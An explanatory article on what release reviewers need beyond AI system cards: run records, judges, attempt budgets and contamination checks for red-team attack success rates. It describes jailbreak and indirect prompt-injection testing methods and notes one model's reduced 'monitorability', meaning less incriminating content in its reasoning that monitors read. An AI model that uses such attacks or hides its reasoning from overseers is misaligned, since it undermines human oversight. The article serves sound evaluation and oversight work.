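# Release evidence packages for AI systems: what a release review needs beyond the system card

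## What a system card tells a release review and what it leaves out

In a release review, reviewers decide whether the evidence supports releasing an AI system. The reviewers may be the developer's staff or an outside body such as a government institute or an auditor. They seldom run every test themselves, so they have to judge how far to rely on other people's results. For large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, many of the published results appear in a system card, the developer's own account of a system, its safeguards and its test results.

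A system card is a summary that gives scores but usually leaves out the records someone else would need to reproduce them. The card and those records together make up an evidence package.

In an invented example, a developer's system card has one line on adversarial testing, which reports that testers put 500 hostile prompts to the system and 10 succeeded, an attack success rate of 2.0%. A reviewer can confirm that the division is correct but can check almost nothing else about the line. It leaves out who wrote the prompts, what counted as a success and who decided, whether the developer had already trained the system on similar prompts, and whether the testers used the version that customers will get or an earlier one with different filters.

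### The documents and their names

A model card describes what a trained model is for, how it performs, and where it fails. A system card also covers what surrounds the model in use, such as filters on its input and output, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. These can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a reviewer can't infer one configuration's refusal rate from the other's.

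An evaluation report is narrower and describes what testers did and found. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a recent example from outside the developer. SecureBio, which assesses the risk that people will misuse AI in biology, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. It compared several variants that shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) and differed only in their safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along. The model's refusal rate on this task was therefore either close to zero or 100%, depending on the variant and the week it was tested.

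A dataset record describes what a dataset contains, where it came from, and how people labelled, divided and kept it. Existing formats include the datasheet and a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In adversarial testing, the dataset is the collection of prompts.

In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a system do what it should not. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of either attempts or prompts that the judge counts as successful. If a tester tries each prompt several times, these two shares can differ even when they come from the same log.

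### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in their January 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It was to be a short document accompanying a trained model, with the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its error rates for different groups of people. The paper's examples were a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores comments for toxicity. Each does one job, so a page or two can cover most of what a user needs to know. General-purpose models fit the format badly because nobody can list all their uses and much of their safety depends on the filters and monitoring around them. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in March 2023, which described testing by more than 50 outside experts. Anthropic called its documents model cards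 until 2025 and system cards after that, while Google kept the older name for its Gemini models, so the name does not reliably indicate what a document contains. Developers do not have to follow a common format, though some laws now require particular disclosures.

### What system cards do well

Current system cards are far broader than the 2019 proposal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers harmful requests, protections for users under 18, attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, health advice, factual errors, deception of users, and how the model behaves when a restriction blocks its task. It also has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and its assessment of dangerous capabilities begins after page 70. The card gives a reviewer a good account of which risks the developer considered.

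Developers also publish unfavorable results. Near the top of the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model's "monitorability" had declined. The model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information into the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical commentary on that card, notes that OpenAI disclosed regressions in jailbreak resistance and had adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response. Mowshowitz has many criticisms of the models but approves of the plain reporting.

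Corrections to system cards appear in dated change logs. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because the earlier evaluations had been misconfigured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and listed corrections two days later, one of which changed the model's best-performing effort setting on a business simulation from "max" to "high". Nobody could have spotted either mistake from the score alone. The companies deserve credit for correcting them publicly, but the corrections also show how easily a setup error gets into a finished card.

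OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from older cards with those in newer ones. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI disclosed that it had removed from a public set of jailbreak prompts every example that all its models, including old ones, consistently handled safely. This makes all the models look worse. OpenAI also traced some of one model's apparent errors to the grader, and a faulty grader can raise or lower scores.

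A system card sometimes gives enough detail for a reader to recalculate part of a result. HealthBench Professional, which tests a model's usefulness and safety for clinicians, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. The extra 1,185 characters lead to a deduction of about 3.5 points (1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47), which gives the published score of 64.7. A reader can confirm this adjustment but not the original 68.2.

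### Three red-team tests in a current card

The robustness section of the same card is less generous. It includes three tests that bear directly on misuse.

One test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round the model's training to refuse. OpenAI had attacker models, including its own GPT-Red, write the jailbreaks, and it reports the share that Astra refused. Another test lets the attacker converse with the model and change its approach in response to the replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts, so the test gets stricter as the attacker is allowed more attempts.

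The company Gray Swan ran the remaining test, which covered indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a file, to steer the agent towards a harmful action. On 1,810 curated attacks, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are the probability that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over the behaviours tested. The invented card doesn't give the number of attempts behind its 2.0%, so that figure may not be comparable with the 8.5%.

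The table sets out what OpenAI's account of each test contains.

| | Fixed jailbreak set | Conversational jailbreak test | Gray Swan prompt-injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the score | Refusal rate, with 95% confidence intervals | Share of cases with no unsafe help in *n* attempts | 8.5% estimated ASR over 15 attempts |
| Tested system | Model without production safeguards | Model without production safeguards | Checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
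| Number of prompts | None in the text | None in the text | 1,810 attacks |
| Origin of prompts | Attacker models, including GPT-Red | Adaptive attackers from internal red-teaming | Gray Swan's arenas, first quarter and April 2026 |
| Labelling rule | "Unsafe assistance", with no definition | Whether the answer could meaningfully help a harmful request | Kinds of harmful action, with no rule for deciding |
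| Judge | None named | None named | None named |
| Split | Half the prompts from an attacker that supplied no training data | Attackers held out from training | No statement |
| Items left out or withheld | No selection rule | No selection rule | "Curated", with no selection rule |
| What the tester keeps | No statement | No statement | No statement |

OpenAI handles splits better than anything else here. It kept one attacker's prompts out of training and built half the fixed set from them, to test whether the model had learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones in its training data. This is good practice, and the card explains it clearly. There is no such assurance for the Gray Swan attacks. They date from months before the release, so some of them, or close copies, could have reached the training data, and the cards do little to settle whether any did. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5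 System Card* page for GPT-5.2 says in one sentence that training data came from the public internet, third parties, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Fable 5.

The more serious omission is the judge. A phrase like "could meaningfully facilitate" a harmful request is open to interpretation. Two careful people could read the same partial answer and disagree on whether the attack succeeded or the model refused and gave some harmless background. A language model acting as judge would add its own biases. Without the scoring rule and the judge, an outsider with all the prompts and access to the model would still be measuring something different.

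The word "curated" means that somebody picked the 1,810 attacks from a larger pool, but it doesn't specify how. Attacks vary in difficulty, so the same system could score well or badly depending on which ones were picked.

This analysis covers only the published card. OpenAI may hold all the missing records, and it has a sound reason not to publish attack prompts where attackers can collect them. Unlike general readers, release reviewers can ask for the records in confidence. One company's card also can't represent those of the whole industry.

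### How common the gaps are

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for reporting evaluations and measures how much of it could be filled in from public information. The project comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on evaluation practice.

The format came from a literature review. The team kept 52 of 748 candidate papers, all published between 2020 and 2025, that proposed ways of evaluating AI systems or reporting the results. Two reviewers extracted 730 separate recommendations and sorted them, agreeing closely on the categories. The team then arranged the recommendations by stage: designing the test, preparing for it, running it, what happens to the data afterward, and publication. Interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff helped the team refine the platform. The paper reports 10 interviews in its abstract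 but 12 in its body.

The corpus covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method. The number of results is 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the body, a difference too small to affect anything below. Software collected some results from evaluation tools and public leaderboards, and volunteers contributed others. The team then grouped the results by model, benchmark (or part of a benchmark) and metric, which gave 50,461 combinations.

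The main finding is that 96.5% of these combinations lack at least one item of the setup information needed to run the test again. The other 1,763 combinations, or 3.5%, have all the required information, but little is required. For an ordinary test, Reuel and colleagues require only the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of the output. A result is flagged if any required item is missing from the record. For agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps with tools, the requirements also include the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. No agentic result in the corpus had either.

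| Measure in the corpus | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations with no maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Combinations with no temperature | 93.9% |
| Combinations lacking at least one required setting | 96.5% |
| Settings present in developers' own reports, 180 matched cases | 0.0% |
| Settings present in outside parties' reports, same cases | 16.6% |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7% |
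| Model–benchmark pairs with only one reporting party | 98.2% |

Suppose the developer also printed the temperature and maximum output length beside the invented card's 2.0% (10 successes in 500 prompts). Under this test, the score would lose its flag and join the best-documented 3.5%. The reviewer still could not reproduce it without the prompts, the labelling rule, the judge and the system version, so 3.5% is an optimistic estimate of how many red-team scores are documented well enough to reproduce. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their minimum leaves out random seeds and hardware, and that their format does not yet have a structured field for contamination, the presence of test items in training data.

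In another respect it may be too harsh. The software checks whether a setting appears in the collected record, so if a developer gives the temperature in an appendix but the leaderboard the software reads omits it, the result counts as undocumented. The comparison between developers and outside parties has the same weakness, since outside parties often use standard tools that automatically log settings in a form the project's software can import. I read the 0.0% as a finding about what reaches a reader who looks in the usual places, not as proof that developers never write their settings down.

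The completeness figure needs even more caution. Reuel and colleagues score each benchmark on 28 fields, such as its purpose, scoring method and known limitations. A simple field scores 0 or 1, a field with several parts scores the fraction filled in, and the benchmark's completeness is the average of the 28. The median is 10.7%, equivalent to three full fields out of 28. Much of the information comes from a separate tool that writes benchmark descriptions automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median benchmark has no such description, so the 10.7% probably reflects the tool's limited coverage at least as much as the quality of the benchmarks' own documentation. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 fields filled.

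The clearest evidence that setup matters comes from the few scores that more than one party reported. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations applied the same metric to the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9%. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so that gap may come from two different models under one label. If so, the tested system was not properly recorded, which misleads a reader as badly as a difference in setup would.

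Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results come from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks. But the corpus includes only benchmarks whose results reached a public repository, and a developer's private set of attack prompts, which nobody else can run, would rarely appear there, so the low figure is less reassuring than it looks. Reuel and colleagues also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test. A poor test can be fully documented, and someone would have to check the documentation against the data to find the problem.

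### The records in an evidence package

The recommendations that Reuel and colleagues collected cover most of what a release review should request, including scoring and its validation, splits and held-out items, contamination, run logs, data access, and later use. The records below apply these recommendations to a red-team score. The questions refer to the invented result of 10 successes in 500 prompts.

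| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| System card | What does the developer claim, about which system and which risks? |
| Record of the tested system | Which model version, instructions, tools and safeguards met the 500 prompts, and will customers get the same ones? |
| Run record | With what settings, on what dates and with how many attempts per prompt did the test run, and what went wrong on the way? |
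| Dataset record, with provenance | Who or what wrote the prompts, and how did anyone select or alter them afterwards? |
| Labelling guidance | What exactly counts as a success? |
| Judge record | Who or what applied the guidance, and how often does a second careful reader agree? |
| Item-level results | Which 10 prompts succeeded, and do the individual outcomes add up to the published total? |
| Rules for sensitive fields | What did the developer remove or restrict, and who may see the original? |
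| Split record and contamination check | Which prompts, or close copies of them, did the developer use in training or tuning? |
| Retention rule | What will still exist when someone wants to run the test again, who holds it, and when do they delete it? |

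## Why a red-team score cannot be reproduced from the number alone

Suppose a reviewer with access to the system in the invented case tries to reproduce its score of 2.0% (10 successes in 500 prompts). The reviewer has to find 500 prompts, decide how to word them and how many times to send each one, pick the system's settings, and choose who or what will grade the answers. Two careful reviewers could make all these choices sensibly and still get very different scores, one several times the other.

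### The inputs to an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a notation that brings these choices into the open. Slightly adapted, the outcome of attempt *k* on prompt *i* is

x(i, k) = J( L( τₖ(Pᵢ); φ ); Pᵢ )

and the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ A( x(i, 1), …, x(i, K) )

P is a base prompt, a plain statement of what the attacker wants, and the test has n of them. τ is any change the attacker makes to the wording before sending it, such as adding text or translating it. L is the system, and φ is its settings, including the developer's standing instructions, the temperature and the maximum answer length. J is the judge, which takes the answer and the original request and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. K is the number of attempts at each prompt. A is the rule that combines the K outcomes for a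 prompt into one result, and the formula averages these results over all n prompts.

For the invented card, n is 500 and the results add up to 10. The card gives nothing else in the formula.

The rule for combining repeated attempts at the same prompt is easy to overlook. A common rule counts a prompt as a success if any attempt works, which suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer and can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the role of chance in jailbreaks, instead counts a prompt only if every attempt works, which measures how reliably an attack works. Extra attempts can only raise a score under the "any" rule and can only lower it under the "all" rule. A score reported as the share of all attempts that succeed needs no combining rule.

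Anthropic's September card shows how far apart per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can be. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra protection against prompt injection, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%). Anthropic prints both figures side by side, but a reader who saw only the first would think the model much more resistant to attack than a reader who saw only the second.

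### What the score is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-team scores with the results of a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive three years and 40% of those on the old one do, doctors care about these figures because they estimate what would happen to other patients. An attack success rate is also an estimate. The quantity behind it is the probability that an attack would succeed on a goal drawn from some wider set, and three things define that quantity:

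- the success criteria, which specify the answers that count as undesirable
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how often each kind comes up
- the conditions of the test, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints

The 500 prompts stand in for the distribution of goals and the judge stands in for the success criteria, and either can be a poor substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results can also change significantly with the makeup of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate is therefore not a property of the model alone. A tester can change the rate by changing only the attack procedure or the scoring rule.

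Chouldechova and colleagues say that two scores can be meaningfully compared when they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however large the trials are. The second is measurement validity, which means that each score measures the quantity it is supposed to measure. A precise definition is not enough to meet either condition. A tester could define an undesirable answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have no bearing on safety.

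The paper's argument about comparing systems and attack methods also applies to reproducing a score, because a re-run compares a new result with an old one. If the reviewer of the invented system gets 4% where the card reports 2.0%, the developer may have made a mistake, or the reviewer may have estimated a different quantity. Getting 2.0% again wouldn't show that both runs estimated the same quantity, since the effects of harder prompts and a more lenient judge could cancel out.

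### Mismatched comparisons and the 100-prompt experiment

Published research contains many mismatches of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one from Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, which samples many answers under different settings, and 0.31 for a rival that optimises a piece of text added to the prompt. They collected eight answers under each of 49 settings for their own method, or 392 answers per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. They collected one answer per prompt for the rival method.

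Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The 0.89 and the 0.31 are therefore estimates of different quantities. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but comparing these two numbers can't show that.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the high score came from the settings and how much from the repetition. They collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings, and later added two higher temperatures. On the 13B chat model, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily as the settings allowed more randomness.

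The explanation is that raising the temperature changed how the chances of success were spread across prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on any given try, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small one, so the average barely changed. Small chances matter more over repeated tries. A prompt with a 5% chance succeeds at least once in 49 tries about 92% of the time, while a prompt with no chance still fails. The single-answer rate rose more clearly for the smaller 7B chat model, so the average does not always stay flat.

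Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar with 160 prompts from a large study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods. Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries but took their baseline, the success rate of the unaltered prompts, from a single answer per prompt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to credit the elaborate methods with much until someone has tested them against plain repetition.

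*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect at an ordinary temperature. None of 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B succeeded when the model answered each one once, but half succeeded at least once when it answered each one 100 times, according to a language-model judge. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted all 50 as succeeding at least once in 100 answers. This was one run on a small, old model, and the rates for current systems may be very different.

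Repetition aside, a higher success rate for one kind of harm may just mean that the prompts on that topic were easier, though researchers often conclude that the system is weaker there. Some prompts are not harmful. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for two OpenAI models in the category "Political Activities". Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's usage policy and found that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy in one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something. If the ten successes on the invented card came from prompts like these, the system may not have failed.

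Papers often define the success rate ambiguously, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that the released code frequently omits the calculation. The existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyze, so they had to run their own experiments. They also found that the model occasionally gave two slightly different answers under settings that should have produced the same one every time, a problem that a complete list of settings would not have prevented. The cause may have been the number format and the way the software divided the model between graphics cards.

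### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose the testers in the invented case tried each of the 500 prompts once and 10 worked, a success rate of 2.0%. If they had instead tried each prompt ten times and counted it as a success when any attempt worked, the rate would probably have been higher, even with the same prompts and the same system.

If every attempt on every prompt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that all ten attempts on a prompt fail is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. The expected score is 18.3%, or about 91 of the 500 prompts. At the other extreme, if ten prompts always succeed and the other 490 never do, the score stays at 2.0% however many attempts are made. The table adds a case between these extremes. All the numbers are invented.

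| How the chances spread over the 500 prompts | Expected score, one attempt | Expected score, any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 2% chance | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| 50 prompts have a 20% chance, 450 have none | 2.0% | 8.9% |
| 10 prompts always succeed, 490 never do | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the average chance of success per attempt is 2% and the attempts are independent repeats, the expected result is between 2.0% and 18.3%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed 18.3%.

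If the testers tried each prompt only once, the reviewer could not use prompt-by-prompt results to determine which row is right, because ten successes and 490 failures would fit all three rows. The reviewer needs the outcome of each of several attempts per prompt.

Real systems fall between the extremes. If every attempt in Gray Swan's coding test had the same independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken 99.6% of the scenarios, or practically all 40. Thirteen remained unbroken, so the successes must have clustered in the weaker scenarios.

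*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this clustering to forecast the score at larger numbers of attempts. It models the prompts' chances of success with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts with at least one success is then roughly 1 − c × N^(−α), where c and α come from fitting the curve to the data. A small α means that many prompts have almost no chance of success, so the score rises slowly as N grows. From 100 attempts per prompt, the method predicted the score at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. The method needs the number of successes for each prompt, which the invented card doesn't give.

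More attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In a test by Feng and colleagues against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was weaker at one attempt was stronger at 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on another small model, Vicuna 7B. A method that rewrites prompts first beat one based on a fictional scenario by 64% to 32%. When both were limited to five answers per request, which was fewer than before for the rewriting method and more for the fictional scenario, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting method from five lines of search to one, so the number of answers may not account for the whole reversal.

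The card's 2.0% may instead already include ten attempts at each of the 500 prompts. Under the "any" rule, which counts a prompt if at least one attempt succeeds, the ten successful prompts each worked between one and ten times, so between 10 and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeeded (0.2% to 2.0%). Under the "all" rule, which counts a prompt only if every attempt succeeds, those ten prompts worked every time and the other 490 could each have worked up to nine times, so up to 4,510 attempts could have succeeded (90.2%).

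A developer can remove this ambiguity by publishing scores for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, and the 200-attempt rate was 57.1% with safeguards on.

The alteration τ causes a similar problem, because many attacks come in variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 variants of one attack on the same 100 prompts. The attack teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of the prompts and the average variant on 15.9%. For every prompt, at least one variant succeeded. A card could therefore report 81%, 15.9% or 100% as the attack's success rate.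 The invented card's 2.0% could be the score of the testers' best variant, in which case an attacker who tried every variant would succeed on more prompts.

### The input each missing record would supply

The records in an evidence package correspond to parts of the formula. The table lists each record missing from the invented card and the input that is unknown without it.

| Missing record | Input left unknown | What can go wrong in a re-run |
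|---|---|---|
| Record of the tested system | L, and the developer's part of φ | The reviewer tests a version with different filters or instructions |
| Run record | The rest of φ, τ, K and A | The reviewer tries each prompt once where the testers tried ten times |
| Dataset record, with provenance | P, and the wider set of goals it stands for | The new prompts are easier or harder than the old ones |
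| Labelling guidance | The success criteria behind J | A vague, partly harmful answer counts in one test and not in the other |
| Judge record | J | A different judge makes different mistakes |
| Item-level results | Each x(i, k) | The totals differ and nobody can find the prompts responsible |
| Rules for sensitive fields | Whether the P supplied is the P tested | An edited prompt no longer works as an attack |
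| Split record and contamination check | Whether L had already met P in training | A low score reflects familiarity with these 500 prompts |
| Retention rule | Whether L, P and J still exist | The developer has retired the model or deleted the prompts |

Some of these gaps are hard to close, especially where the prompts are dangerous to share. But the developer could state K and A in one sentence, and that alone would rule out most of the readings above.

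### Looking for failures and tracking progress

Many red-teamers would object that they are not trying to measure a rate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, has a lesson headed "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". New capabilities can bring harms that no existing set of prompts covers, so testers explore, and their findings help define those harms. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism because it supplies what they call an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can do something undesirable. Kaur points out that a reproducible failure shows that the system is capable of the behaviour, while a clean result gives very little evidence about whether some other method would bring it out.

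They are right, so the ten successes in the invented case may be more useful to a reviewer than the 2.0%. To confirm them, the reviewer needs the ten prompts and answers, the success criteria, and the system with its settings, but hardly needs the other 490 prompts. However, the developer reported the successes as a percentage of 500 prompts, which is a claim about how often the system fails. Exploratory testers drop dead ends and pursue whatever looks promising, so their 500 prompts may not be a fair sample of anything, and the percentage depends partly on when they stopped.

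Failure rates are still useful, because examples can't show that a failure is rare. Kaur calculates that if a system failed on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent prompts would be less than 5%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1% for prompts of that kind and under that scoring rule. For much rarer failures, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical.

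A developer might also make the stronger objection that a private score is useful even if nobody else can reproduce it. If a team keeps the prompts, settings, attempts and judge fixed, and the score falls from 2.0% to 1.0% between two versions of the system, the team has probably learned something, because both scores estimate the same kind of quantity.

Keeping every test setting fixed is difficult. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used the model's extended reasoning, because the default in Anthropic's interface had changed and the test software had not set the option explicitly. Anyone using those results to track the effect of extended reasoning would have been misled.

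A test can also change on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on the model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general prompt-injection test. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for Opus 5. By then the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had started to require outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on. A team that saw only the two percentages might conclude that the model had become less secure.

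Even repeating a test exactly can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer that runs the same test on two versions of a system, not knowing that the test items have entered the newer version's training data, which makes the comparison worthless. In the invented case, a fall from 2.0% to 1.0% might mean only that the system had learned to refuse some of these 500 prompts. To rule that out, the team would need most of the records that an outside reviewer would ask for, although it would not have to share them.

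Reviewers also have to decide whether the system is safe enough, and a falling score can't establish that. A drop to 1.0% may be real progress, but if the test allowed one attempt per prompt and attackers will make hundreds, the system could still fail on a large share of the requests that matter.

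## Recording the tested system and the test run

In the invented case, suppose the developer sent each of the 500 prompts once and saved every answer before and after its output filter, a separate program that reads the model's answers and blocks those that look harmful. The model gave 20 harmful answers (4.0%). The filter blocked 10 of them, so the other 10 reached the user, and the developer reported a harmful-answer rate of 2.0%.

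The card reports a rate of 2.0% but doesn't mention that the developer tested the model with a filter. A reviewer who tests the model without the filter will get about 4.0% and may suspect the developer of understating the problem. Another reviewer may take 2.0% as the rate for the model alone, assume that the filter will halve it, and tell colleagues to expect 1.0% in the released product. Neither can repeat the test, because the card doesn't identify the tested system.

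It is also unclear how much the filter helps. Suppose those 20 prompts always draw a harmful answer, worded differently each time, and the filter has an independent 50% chance of catching each answer. An attacker who sends one of these prompts ten times has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer through, which brings the success rate back to almost 4.0%. If the filter instead blocks every answer on ten of the topics, the rate stays at 2.0%. A log with one attempt per prompt could look the same in both cases.

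### The run record, field by field

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) contains a checklist for record-keeping. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first best-practice guidance. *Best Practice* covers automated tests, mainly of capabilities, and excludes red-team testing, even automated refusal tests. Most of its advice on records also applies to red-team tests, because they too send prompts to a model and grade the answers.

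An invented run record for the 500 prompts might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot of 14 September 2026, with a hash of its weights |
| System prompt | Full text, 412 words |
| Safeguards | No input filter; output filter version 3.2, which blocks at a risk score of 0.80 |
| Tools | None |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, reasoning effort "medium" |
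| Token limit | 4,000 per answer, including reasoning |
| Attempt budget | One attempt per prompt, with no change to the wording |
| Test software | Version 2.1.0, with its commit hash |
| Seeds | None, because the service does not accept them |
| Dates | 21 September 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC |
| Failed or excluded runs | Seven timeouts, with an answer on the second try each time; no exclusions |
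| Item-level results | 500 rows: 480 refusals or harmless answers, 10 harmful answers that the filter blocked, 10 that reached the user |

A product name is not enough to identify the model version. Reuel and colleagues had to write software to match labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which different sources may use for the same model. If the record has only the product name, a reviewer may test newer weights that the developer has trained to resist these attacks. The score will fall, and the reviewer won't know whether the original score was wrong. For open models, the network also wants the provider's name, since two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

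The record needs the full text of the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. A test might use a system prompt that tells the model to decline every question about weapons. Business customers often write their own system prompts, so they would lose that protection without knowing that the 2.0% result depended on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to report both system and user prompts.

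The network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. A release review also needs each filter's version and threshold, and whether it checks the prompt or the answer. When an input filter blocks a prompt, the model never answers it, so seeing how it would have answered requires a separate run with that filter off. With an output filter, a single run can give both the 4.0% and the 2.0% if the log keeps the blocked answers.

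Tools such as web search or a code interpreter let a system take actions as well as produce text. If the record omits them, a reviewer may run the prompts on a system that cannot send email and count every attempt to make it send one as a failed attack. Tools that read the live web may return different results later because pages change, so testers should save what each tool returned.

Sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, control how the model picks each word. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to p. Many current models also have a reasoning-effort setting. Testers should record the values used in the run, including any defaults. An unrecorded default caused runs in Anthropic's earlier cards to be mislabelled "without thinking".

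If the test record omits the token limit, a system can look safer than it is. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A low limit may cut off an answer after a polite introduction and before the harmful part, and the judge will record a failed attack. If the limit also covers the model's reasoning, the model may use all its tokens before answering and return nothing, which poorly written scoring software will count as a refusal.

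The attempt budget includes the number of tries per prompt and the rule for combining their results. If another model writes or revises the attacks, testers also need to record its version and settings, whether it saw the system's replies, and when it had to stop. The network left red-teaming out, so it asks only for the jailbreak methods and their observed effects.

Test software sends the prompts, collects the answers and passes them to the judge, and an error at any of these steps changes the score. The network recommends version numbers in which the first number changes when the design of the test changes significantly and the last changes when somebody fixes a bug. It also recommends recording the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. Without the hash, a reviewer may run a corrected version and be unable to reproduce a score that came from a bug.

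A seed is the starting value for the random-number generator used to choose among likely words. With the seed, the same software and an unchanged model, testers can usually regenerate a particular harmful answer and examine it. Otherwise, they can only check whether the overall rate of harmful answers is similar.

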